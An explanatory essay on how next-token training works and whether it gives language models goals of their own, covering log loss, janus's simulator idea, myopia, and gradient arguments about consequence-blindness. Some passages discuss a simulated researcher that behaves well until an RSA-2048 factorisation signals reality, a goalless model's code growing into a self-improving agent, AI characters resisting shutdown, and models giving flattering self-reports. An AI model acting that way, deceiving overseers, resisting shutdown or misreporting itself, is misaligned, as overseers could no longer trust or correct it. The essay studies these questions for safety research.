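# Short-sighted training and simulated goals: what next-token prediction does and does not make a language model want

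## How a language model is trained, and what it means to call it a simulator

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. The finished model can hold a conversation and write computer code and fiction, including fiction whose characters lie to each other and plan years ahead. This raises the question of whether the model acquires its own aims about the world, or whether the aims in its output belong only to the people and characters it writes about. Some researchers in AI safety argue that training gives a model little reason to acquire such aims, because each prediction is compared with text that already exists, regardless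 of what the prediction might cause.

### Next-token prediction and log loss

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark; for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Next-token prediction means training a model to assign probabilities to the next token of a text, given everything before it. The writer who posts under the name janus, whose essay on the subject comes up below, illustrated this with the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four training pairs:

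| Text so far | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| The | answer |
| The answer | is |
| The answer is | a |
| The answer is a | question |

During training, the model predicts each word once, then uses it as context for predicting later words. The text provides both the context and the correct next word, so nobody has to label it.

Predicting the next token is a simple task, but doing it well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. To assign high probability to the right digits, a network needs something equivalent to the procedure for multiplying large numbers. Similarly, predicting the moves in a chess game record takes a grasp of the rules.

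The penalty for a prediction is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, derive it from a more general measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a text with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss at position t is

loss = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

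and training lowers the average of this quantity over all positions. In the textbook's running example, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. A probability of 1 for the right token would cost nothing.

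Log loss also penalizes false confidence. Suppose "is" follows a context in 70 percent of cases and "was" follows in the other 30. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives "is" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever "was" follows. In general, if the true frequencies are p and the model assigns probabilities q, the average loss is −Σ p log q, which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining loss of 0.61 comes from uncertainty in the text, and further training on such text would not remove it.

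### Training and generation

During training, the model always receives the true text. Suppose the true text is "The answer is", but after "The answer" the model puts nearly all its probability on "was". Its loss is large, and it still makes its next prediction from "The answer is". Jurafsky and Martin describe this procedure, known as teacher forcing, as ignoring the model's own prediction and feeding in the correct history at every step. The model's predictions change its parameters through the loss, but they never change the text it receives next.

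Generation works differently. The user supplies a prompt, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds that token to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. A text made by repeating these steps is a rollout. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) writes one step as an operation that applies the model and appends the result:

f̄(X) = X ∥ f(X)

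Here X is the text so far, f(X) is the new token and ∥ means joining the two. An odd word early in a rollout can therefore change everything after it, whereas an odd prediction in training has no effect on the words that follow. Discussions of language models often use "next-token prediction" for both procedures, so *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives them separate formal definitions. Almost every claim about what the training encourages depends on this distinction.

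The outer objective is the quantity that training optimises, which for next-token prediction is the average log loss. A trained network does not necessarily pursue its outer objective, or any goal at all. If it pursues something else, researchers call this inner misalignment. An example would be a text predictor that shifted its probabilities towards flattering accounts of its manufacturer, even though this increased its log loss. An instrumental goal is something wanted only as a means, such as staying switched on in order to finish a task. A base model has had only next-token training. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent, often by reinforcement learning, which reinforces outputs that score well.

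### Where the simulator idea came from

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, janus published a long essay called "Simulators", which came out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The essay was about base models from the generation of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. "Simulators" argued that the existing vocabulary for thinking about advanced AI did not fit these models.

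The terms "agent", "genie", "oracle" and "tool" predate today's language models. Earlier theorists had no powerful systems to examine, so they sorted imaginary ones by how they would be motivated. Scott Alexander, who summarised the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the main types using the example of global warming. An agent has the built-in goal of stopping it and acts without further instruction. A genie carries out an order, such as sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for another. An oracle answers the question of how best to stop global warming and does nothing more. Theorists also described tools, meaning software built for a single kind of task.

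janus argued that a base model is none of these, although it can be made to resemble any of them. It is a poor oracle because training favours likely text over true text: where people usually get a question wrong, the best prediction of what they will write is the usual mistake. Alexander retells a case from the essay in which a user asked a question and received a foolish answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and received a good one. The knowledge was available both times. Only the second prompt described a document in which a clever answer was the likely continuation. Nor is a base model much of a genie, since it may respond to a command by carrying on the document in which such a command would appear.

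The objection to calling the model an "agent" matters most for the question of goals. A base model will continue a smuggler's scheme to cross a border and, given a different opening, will continue the customs officer's plan to stop him. Neither plan persists after the scene ends. The only single goal that accounts for this behaviour is "complete the text", and janus thought attributing that goal to the model was as empty as describing physics as an agent whose goal is for events to obey physical law.

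The essay used the term "simulator" for a model trained to predict a body of data and then sampled repeatedly to generate continuations of it. A person, agent or process that appears in the generated text is a simulated character, which janus calls a "simulacrum".

The comparison with physics shows why a simulator and its characters need separate names. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen in a chemistry exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student's lack of knowledge, because another student under the same laws may pass. On janus's account, a language model relates to its characters roughly as physical law relates to the students. Marks and colleagues report a story completed by the base version of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post. David has wanted the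 same post for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. The ambition is David's, and a reader who attributes it to the model makes the same mistake as someone who attributes a student's ignorance of chemistry to the laws of physics. janus built a more general claim on this distinction, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which concerns the range of goals that simulated characters can have.

The comparison with physical law is limited because a model has only an approximation learned from examples, and a page or two of text leaves out most of the situation that produced it. The term "simulator" has also misled readers into thinking that the network must work by reconstructing the writer's mind and running it forward. One objection to the essay uses a text in which a hash, a scrambled code computed from some original string, appears before the string itself. The writer had the string first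 and pasted the two in reverse order, so imitating the writer's thinking would not help a predictor that has only the hash. It is safer to read the term as meaning that repeated sampling from the model is a simulation, in which the text evolves and the model is the rule for the next step, however the network computes that rule.

### Three senses of myopia

Safety researchers were interested in short-sighted systems, which they call myopic, before language models became prominent. They worried that a capable system with almost any long-range goal would find it useful to gather power, or to behave well under supervision in order to act differently later. Both are instrumental goals, useful only for what they make possible later, so a system that ignores later outcomes has no instrumental reason to pursue them. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the hope that a system concerned only with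 present reward would not deceive, because deception gives up reward now for reward later. The same post warns that a short time horizon fails to rule out deception in several cases, and that short-sighted training may not be enough to produce short-sighted thinking.

"Myopic" covers several different properties. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, posted from the janus account on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2023, separates three of them and examines which ones next-token training has.

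Next-token training does not encourage cognitive myopia, which means not thinking about the future at all. A model can better predict the next move in a chess game between strong players if it works out how the opponent could reply several moves later, because the players did so too. The later moves matter here only because considering them helps the model predict the next one.

Next-token training is not value-myopic either. A value-myopic model would place no value on anything beyond its present prediction, so it would do no computation at one token to help predict a later one. According to research cited in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a language model that has read "The Eiffel Tower" already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". This happens because most current language models are transformers, a network design in which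 computation at one token can draw on computation at earlier ones. Training therefore shapes the earlier computation partly to improve later predictions.

In the post's analysis, next-token training is consequence-blind, meaning that outputs are chosen without regard to what they will cause. Suppose that a rare surname comes next in a training text and that a full stop would lead to something much easier to predict. The model gains nothing by raising the probability of the full stop, because the surname and the rest of the original text will follow whatever it predicts. This assumes that the training text is independent of the model, as it is when people wrote it without the model's help. According to the post, the assumption partly fails once model-written text enters the training data.

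"Short-sighted" is a loose description of next-token training, and two of its three possible meanings are wrong. The case against long-range aims depends on the third, consequence-blindness. Consequence-blindness doesn't restrict what a model writes, so a consequence-blind model that predicts power-hungry people will write speeches that seek power for the character in the story. The post's conclusions are about what training rewards, and they do not guarantee that the trained network has the same property.

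### Base models and the systems in use

The assistants and agents in use in 2026 are base models that have gone through heavy post-training, so few people now use a bare predictor. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods, including further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific report on AI safety, describes a growing reliance on post-training to improve capabilities.

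The argument from consequence-blindness therefore applies mainly to the base model. Researchers disagree about how much of it still holds after post-training. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly refines one simulated character, the Assistant, within a model that still works by simulating characters, though they are unsure how complete that account is. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suspect a larger change. They followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its stages of training and measured how spread out its predictions were on its own text and on text from other models. The base model showed essentially no difference between the two. After the first stage of post-training, its predictions were less spread out on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the Assistant's part of a conversation. Later stages extended the effect to other formats.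 Being more confident on its own text is far from having a goal, but the result shows that post-training can make a model respond differently to its own output, which next-token training on other people's text did not reward.

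## The prediction objective favours no goal, while simulated characters have their own

According to the tabula rasa ("blank slate") claim, the prediction objective, which is to lower the log loss, does not itself favour any goal about the world, such as honesty, profit or survival, so goals in the output come from the data and the prompt. This claim is separate from consequence-blindness, which is about what follows a prediction. It can be derived from the formula for the loss in a few lines of algebra, but the algebra covers only the objective. A trained model also depends on its data and on how it handles new prompts.

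### What the formula rewards

Fix one context, such as a question that somebody has just asked in a story. Let p(x) be the share of texts in the data that continue with token x, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average log loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's.

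The divergence is never negative. The inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, with z = q(x)/p(x), implies that Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero because each set of probabilities sums to one. The divergence is the same sum with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q matches p for every token. Log loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data's own conditional distribution, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

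Neither part includes a term for what happens in the world. Being true, kind or profitable affects a continuation's loss only if it influenced how often writers chose that continuation.

Suppose ten texts in the data contain the same scene. A boy has broken a vase, and his mother asks whether he did it. In eight texts he lies and says "No", and in the other two he admits it. The table gives the average loss in bits for four models. The last column repeats the calculation for data in which only two of the ten boys lie.

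| Probability the model gives to the lie | Loss if 8 of 10 boys lie | Loss if 2 of 10 boys lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.924 | 3.472 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 1.922 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 1.922 | 0.722 |

When eight boys lie, the best possible loss is 0.722 bits, which is the entropy of the ten texts. A model whose bias against lying led it to answer 50/50 would have a loss of 1 bit, and the extra 0.278 is its divergence from the data. A bias towards lying also raises the loss, as the first row shows. When eight boys tell the truth instead, the best loss is still 0.722 bits and the 50/50 model's loss is still 1 bit, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is the lie.

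If we swap any texts with others throughout the data, and swap the model's probabilities in the same way, the loss stays the same because it sums the same terms in a different order. The objective therefore cannot favour honesty over dishonesty, since swapping honest and dishonest texts in this way does not change the loss.

A training signal that favours an outcome lacks the symmetry. For example, engineers might give each answer a score R(x) for truthfulness, sample answers from the model and train it to raise the average score, Σ q(x) R(x). The highest-scoring model would always admit to breaking the vase, however many of the ten boys lied.

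The objective does reward accurate prediction, but a model can achieve that perfectly without anything in the world being different.

### The prediction orthogonality thesis

If the formula treats all texts alike, a predictor should be able to learn the behaviour of characters with any goal, given data that shows it. janus's prediction orthogonality thesis is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's power. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) brought the thesis into the academic literature as a hypothesis about language models.

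The name refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, devote itself to making paperclips. janus added the premise that agents are in principle predictable. If an agent with some combination of goal and intelligence is possible, then a good enough predictor can predict its behaviour, and sampling from those predictions produces a character who behaves as that agent would.

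In Bostrom's version, one system has one goal, whereas in janus's, a single model can produce many agents with opposed goals, sometimes in the same scene. The predictor's skill is also separate from the skill of the agent it predicts. For example, a better model can write a beginner's chess blunders more accurately than a weaker model could, without making the beginner play any better.

The model's skill sets an upper limit on a character's skill, but no lower limit. A story can introduce a woman as the greatest chess player alive, but the model still has to come up with her moves. If it plays like a decent club player, so will she. The limit is somewhat higher than what the model can do in a single prediction, because a character who works through a problem over several pages can use many predictions in a row.

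The thesis concerns which characters are possible, not how likely each one is. It also assumes that the trained network predicts in the way its outer objective rewards, which is a separate question. Bereska and Gavves pair it with a stronger hypothesis, that a sufficiently optimised text predictor will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. The tabula rasa claim does not depend on this hypothesis, because it concerns only the probabilities that minimise the loss, however the network computes them.

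### Why a utility function describes text badly

Theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected number. janus argued that this is a poor description of the text a language model learns from, and so of the best predictor of that text.

People in text seldom do what would best serve their goals. They follow habits and social norms, change their minds and make mistakes. Their goals also conflict from one document to the next. The training data may include both the prosecution's and the defence's closing speeches, for example, and a good predictor must continue both. Many tokens don't advance anyone's goal. To predict the year in a timestamp, a model needs knowledge of the world rather than of any character's plans.

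A model trained with log loss also handles uncertainty differently from a utility maximiser. A utility maximiser paid for each correct guess about the boy and the vase would guess "No" every time, because "No" is right in eight cases out of ten. Log loss instead rewards a model for giving "No" a probability of 0.8, so sampling from that model produces two honest boys in ten, as in the data.

janus conceded that a utility function can describe any behaviour in a trivial sense. One can always define a function that gives a high value to whatever the system happens to do, but such a function tells us nothing that we could not have learned by listing the behaviour. janus compared a language model to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some patterns in the grid move about and look like agents, while the rule refers only to the present state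 of neighbouring cells.

These reasons depend on the variety of human writing. janus asked what would happen if every training example came from an agent optimised to maximise a reward, but did not answer the question. If a model were trained only on the games of one very strong chess engine, a utility function would describe its data well, since nearly every move serves the aim of winning. The loss formula would still be the same as for a model trained on human writing. How closely a language model's behaviour resembles that of a single-minded agent therefore depends partly on its training data.

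### How single-token predictions produce long plans

A model that predicts one token at a time can write about a character whose plan takes months. This looks puzzling, because the plan covers thousands of tokens and the loss deals with them one by one. The explanation is the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

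P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A model that has every conditional probability right also has the right distribution over whole texts. Repeated sampling from it will produce each kind of text as often as it occurs in the data, including texts in which somebody makes a plan and carries it out.

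A training set might contain a hundred stories about a thief named Mara. In 40 of them she buys a guard's uniform on Monday, and in 36 of those she breaks into the museum on Friday night. In the 60 stories without a uniform, she breaks in only 3 times. A model that has learned the correct conditional probabilities gives the uniform a probability of 0.4 on Monday. On Friday it gives the break-in a probability of 0.9 if the text so far contains the uniform, and 0.05 if it does not. Both events occur in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of its rollouts, as in the data. If the model had learned only how common each event is, both would occur in about 16 percent.

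Mara buys the uniform on Monday because she plans to use it in Friday's robbery, and the writers had her buy it for that purpose. In training, the loss on the word "uniform" depends only on how well the model predicts that word, but the word frequencies in the data already reflect the writers' planning. The model may therefore need to think ahead to get the probability right, as it may when predicting chess moves. For example, "uniform" becomes much more likely if Mara photographed the guards' rota on an earlier page. Thinking ahead in this way doesn't give the model a stake in whether the robbery succeeds.

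Rollouts match the distribution of the text exactly only if the model's conditional probabilities are exact. A real model's probabilities are approximate, and small errors add up over a long text. If each of a hundred steps had a 1 percent chance of departing from Mara's plan, only about 37 percent of rollouts would follow it to the end.

### Whose goal is whose

The same language model can write both a character's plan and its failure, as in a story where a steward plans to poison a duke. He chooses a slow poison so that nobody will connect the death with the dinner, and he bribes the food taster a week ahead. At the dinner, a kitchen maid who saw the bribe swaps the cups, and the steward drinks the poison.

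The steward wants to kill the duke. If the model shared that goal, it would be hard to explain why it put the maid in the kitchen, since nothing obliged it to. The maid wants to save the duke, but a model that shared her goal would be unlikely to have given the steward such a careful plan. Bereska and Gavves make the same point about the hero of an adventure story. Readers expect heroes to have enemies, so a model predicts the story better by adding enemies, even though they are bad for the hero.

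The model predicts a story's author as well as its characters, so the ending may reflect a predicted author's wish to see villains fail. janus described fictional characters as having an implied author whose intentions can run against theirs. Given the opening of a revenge tragedy, the model may predict the duke's death because tragedies tend to end that way. It may also predict an overconfident poisoner's downfall in a newspaper's court report, where no storyteller arranged the ending, because real schemes often fail through overconfidence.

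We can tell these goals apart by changing the text and seeing which remain. The steward's ambition disappears when the scene ends, and the author's preference for justice when the genre changes. A goal of the network's own would have to appear in tragedies, court reports and recipes alike, and the steward's story gives no evidence of one.

### What the data supplies

The prediction objective favours no goal, but people write largely about what they and others want. A model that matches their writing will therefore produce characters with similar wants, in roughly similar proportions. A reader of *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described training as distilling people's goal-directed behaviour into the model.

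A prompt rarely specifies everything about a character, so the model fills in the rest from its training data. If a prompt introduces a lighthouse keeper and then a fire, the likely continuation has him run for the stairs, even though the prompt never mentioned that he wanted to live. If a prompt introduces an artificial intelligence, the model draws on decades of science fiction in which such machines often resist being switched off. A base model could therefore give an AI character the instrumental goal of avoiding shutdown without any training that rewarded survival. The tabula rasa claim is correct that this goal comes from the data, but that does not make the goal rare or harmless.

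The data can also have a moderating effect. Jozdien (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, argues that a predictive model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, whereas an optimiser ranks them by how well they meet a target. Asked for a lot of paperclips, an optimiser might look for the plan that yields the most. A predictive model would more probably describe someone buying a large number from a shop, since that is what people who need paperclips do. Jozdien sees this tendency towards ordinary outcomes as a reason to think predictive models might be safer to use than optimisers.

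The pull weakens when a prompt describes something far from ordinary, and safety researchers have wanted to use such prompts. Jozdien discusses asking a powerful model to simulate a superhuman researcher who could solve open problems in AI safety. The simulated researcher might conclude that it was inside a simulation and form preferences about the world outside. It could then behave well until it saw a sign that its output would have real effects. Jozdien's example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that its factors are extremely hard to find, though anyone can check them by multiplying. A model inventing a fictional scene could not supply the right factors, so their presence would suggest that the scene was real.

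This is speculation about models far stronger than those of 2022, and Jozdien acknowledges that people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously seldom let it affect what they do. Still, the argument requires only that a schemer be a likely enough answer to the prompt, not that the model have a goal.

### Prompts unlike the training data

The derivation above fixed a single context. The full objective averages over all contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs in the data:

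loss = Σ p(c) × [entropy in context c + divergence in context c]

If a context c never occurs in the data, p(c) is zero, so its term in the loss is zero whatever the model does. Two models can therefore have the same loss and behave differently on any prompt that the data does not contain.

Two models could both match all the training stories about lost property, in which people who find a wallet return it 70 percent of the time. A user writes a prompt in which a maintenance robot on a space station finds the access codes to every door. One model treats the robot as it would a person who found a wallet, and usually has it report the codes. The other has learned that machines in space fiction tend to seize control, so it has the robot lock the crew out. Both are reasonable extensions of the data, and the training loss does not favour either.

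Whether a network leans towards one kind of character depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training procedure to settle on some patterns rather than others. The symmetry in the loss formula does not extend to this bias. A network may more easily learn one rule for honest characters and a set of exceptions for dishonest ones, or the reverse, and its behaviour on new prompts would then lean towards honesty or dishonesty.

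janus observed that most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in the training data, and considered the ability to handle them one of the most striking features of language models. Models must carry some version of the data's patterns over to new situations, or they would be useless. But the proof that the best predictor copies the data applies only where there is data to copy. For other prompts, the tabula rasa claim is weaker. The objective gives no reason to expect any particular goal, but it doesn't guarantee that there won't be one.

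### Harm from a model that wants nothing

A predictor with no goals could still be dangerous if people acted on its output. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues this through a short story. The main character has built a text model and checked it for the usual safety concerns. The model has no desires, keeps no memories between runs, and has no information about the date or who is using it.

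The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. In the main version of the story, the user reads the program, sees that it could send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and decides not to run it.

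Veedrac then describes what might happen if the user did run the program. It might crash because the model guessed the wrong command for calling itself, or it might place some annoying orders. Or one of the many copies of the model might notice that the effort lacked coordination and write code to improve it, for instance by recording results for later copies to use. Repeated many times, such steps could produce a large, self-improving system devoted to paperclips, even though no copy of the model would have had that system as a goal. In Veedrac's account, the agent develops in the programs and prompts that connect the copies.

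To write the program, the model had to take into account what the program would do and whether that would count as a better way to get paperclips. Veedrac describes this attention to consequences as traces of consequentialism. These traces are consistent with consequence-blind training, because the model predicts what a helpful expert would write, and an expert answering the question would take the same things into account.

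Veedrac's story is consistent with Jozdien's example, in which a request for paperclips leads to a trip to the shop, because Veedrac's model also starts with the shop. It offers the program only after a request for something better, and under a prompt that presents the answers as coming from a smart and helpful language model. The more strongly a prompt suggests that the answer will be exceptionally effective, the closer the likely answer comes to the most effective one. Veedrac's model is also not quite a base model, because it has had some tuning for informative and honest answers.

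One commenter on Veedrac's post complained that it presents an intuition as an argument, and that it treats agency and optimisation power as independent when, under any reasonable definitions, they are not. This is a fair objection to the broadest reading of the post, that it hardly matters whether a powerful system is an agent. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a system without goals can output instructions that behave like an agent with goals once someone carries them out. Later in the post's story, a crude program grows into a vast coordinated system. Many things would have to go right in succession for that to happen, and a story cannot show how probable that is.

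People who read a character's text can carry out its wishes, just as a computer can. Bereska and Gavves cite a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. In their account, the chatbot's conversation included requests for help in getting out, and it moved him to moral concern. The case shows that a character can affect somebody's actions through text alone, though it falls well short of an escape and leaves open what the model itself was like.

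In Veedrac's story, the last safeguard is a person who reads the program before running it. Developers remove that safeguard when they connect a model to tools that automatically execute its code, and the underlying predictor's lack of goals does not replace it.

### What questionnaires measure

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a large set of test questions that language models had helped to write. One group was labelled "myopic reward". Questions on this theme ask, for example, whether the respondent would take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. A model's answers do not necessarily show how short-sighted the model itself is.

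For a base model, however, a questionnaire is one more document to continue. For example, a question might ask whether the respondent would prefer 100 dollars today or 150 dollars in a month. If it comes at the end of an interview with a gambler who owes money, the likely answer is 100 dollars today, but at the end of an interview with a pension fund manager, it is 150 dollars in a month. The network and its training objective are the same in both cases, and the answer reflects the patience of the character who gives it. If the prompt contains only the question, the model still has to predict some respondent, and the training data determines who that is likely to be.

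The answer may not even reflect a consistent character. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this by randomising the order of the choices in survey questions and the letters assigned to them. A model that responded only to the content of the choices would pick each letter and each position equally often in the long run. Every model tested departed from this by a statistically significant amount on most questions. Preferences for particular letters were more common than preferences for particular positions, and larger models showed less of the position effect but often kept the letter effect. The test was designed to detect small biases, so significance alone does not mean that the letters dominated the answers. But anyone who asks a question with only one ordering and lettering of the choices cannot tell how much of the answer comes from the format.

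These models were from 2023 and earlier. Today's assistants have gone through post-training that gives them a stable way of speaking about themselves, which might make their answers more informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such self-descriptions are really about the model that gives them. They measured how models behave in nine evaluations, which covered conduct such as lying under pressure and exploiting loopholes in a task, and then asked each model to predict its own results. The sycophancy evaluation, for instance, measures how often a model abandons correct answers to academic questions in each subject when the user pushes back.

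Blandfort and Pawar scored each prediction by its correlation with measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation. The study covered twelve model configurations from six companies. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", to find out whether any success came from self-knowledge.

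| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
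| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about their own behaviour were almost useless. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0 percent of the time in every subject. The models predicted better when they saw the exact questions, but they did about as well when asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. A model's behaviour matched other models' predictions about themselves better than it matched the model's own predictions.

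Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer from a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about such assistants. Nothing in next-token training on other people's text, or in later training on human preferences, rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This fits the view that a self-description belongs to a character drawn from the data. The one consistent effect of putting "you" in the question was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below their estimate for AI agents in general.

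When models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions added a small amount of information beyond what other models' behaviour already provided, so the study does not show that models lack all self-knowledge. Larger models showed no clear improvement over smaller ones, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest one. The evaluations did not include choices between present and future rewards, so they bear on the "myopic reward" questions only by analogy. If a model cannot predict how often it will give way in an argument, its stated preference for later rewards is weak evidence of what it would actually choose.

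Accurate self-prediction would not show what the network aims at either. A model that predicted the Assistant's behaviour perfectly would be reliably describing one character, and the network could still have a different aim or none of its own.

For a base model, the loss formula suggests a more direct check. An aim that influenced ordinary predictions would pull the model's probabilities away from the data and increase the divergence. Researchers could compare predictions with real continuations in many unrelated kinds of text, and look for errors that all favour the same outcome in the world. Random errors would not show this pattern, but an inductive bias with no aim behind it could. The check would also miss an aim that affected only prompts unlike anything in the data.

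## Why next-token training does not reward steering the text

A system scored on its predictions could raise its score by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of an article recommender that predicts what its users will click. It could learn more about the users, or it could drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict. A language model might do something similar by favouring words that lead to dull, repetitive text. Next-token training rewards better prediction but not making the text easier to predict, because the text exists before the model sees it.

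This property is called consequence-blindness. As in the earlier example of the rare surname, the original text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compares a consequence-blind model to an agent that follows "lonely causal decision theory". Such an agent treats everyone else's decisions, and its own later ones, as unaffected by what it does now, so it has no reason to help its future self.

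### The missing term in the gradient

Training changes the network's parameters, written θ, in small steps. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each parameter, and each step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, set the gradient of log loss beside the gradient used in reinforcement learning. They were writing about fine-tuning on example answers, but the formula for log loss is the same in next-token training. With x for the context, y for the text that follows and E for an average, it is

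∇ loss = E[ −∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y taken from the data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes y itself and receives a reward r(x, y). The gradient of the average reward, known as the policy gradient, is

∇ reward = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the finished text and multiplies the gradient for every token in that text. An early token therefore becomes more likely if texts that contain it tend to get high rewards. Log loss has no such multiplier, so next-token training raises the probability of each token in the data regardless of what came after it.

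A general formula from Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, shows which term is missing. Suppose that a cost f depends on the parameters and also on a random outcome z, which the model draws with probability p_θ(z). Then

∇ E[ f_θ(z) ] = E[ ∇ f_θ(z) + f_θ(z) ∇ log p_θ(z) ]

The term ∇ f_θ(z) improves the model's performance on a given outcome, for example by making it predict a given sentence more accurately. The term f_θ(z) ∇ log p_θ(z) changes which outcomes occur by making those with high loss less likely, so this term would reward steering. In next-token training, z is drawn from the dataset, and how often a sentence appears there doesn't depend on θ. The gradient of its log probability is therefore zero, and the steering term vanishes.

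One might object that log loss is a kind of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues show that its gradient can be written as a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 when the model's sample exactly matches the text in the data and 0 otherwise. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) likewise classes fine-tuning on fixed text as "off-policy", meaning that the model learns from text another process produced, and gives every token a weight of 1.

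Neither version reintroduces a reward for steering the text. Wu and colleagues' version also weights each match by one divided by its probability, so if the model would produce the right text once in a hundred samples, that match counts a hundred times. The weight exactly cancels the effect of the model's own sampling, and the reward still depends only on matching the data.

### A two-token example

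In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of a model that predicts two things in a row. If the first is 0, the second is easy to predict, and if the first is 1, the second is complicated. Oesterheld observed that training would not make the model predict 0 more often.

Suppose each line of a factory's inspection log has two tokens. The first is 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail, and each occurs in half of the lines. A full stop always follows a 0, and one of eight equally common fault codes follows a 1.

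An honest model gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, so its loss on the first token is 1 bit. Its loss on the second token is zero after a 0 and 3 bits after a 1, which averages 1.5 bits. A steering model gives 0 a probability of 0.9 to try to get more full stops and fewer fault codes. The table compares the two models under ordinary training and under an altered scheme, in which the model's own first token goes into the log and the factory then supplies a second token that fits it.

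| Second token follows | Probability given to 0 | Cost of first token | Cost of second token | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the real first token | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| the real first token | 0.9 | 1.737 | 1.5 | 3.237 |
| the model's first token | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| the model's first token | 0.9 | 1.737 | 0.3 | 2.037 |

In ordinary training, the steering model does worse on the first token and no better on the second, because half of the real lines still contain a fault code. In the altered scheme, only a tenth of the lines contain one, and the model's improvement on the second token outweighs its worse result on the first.

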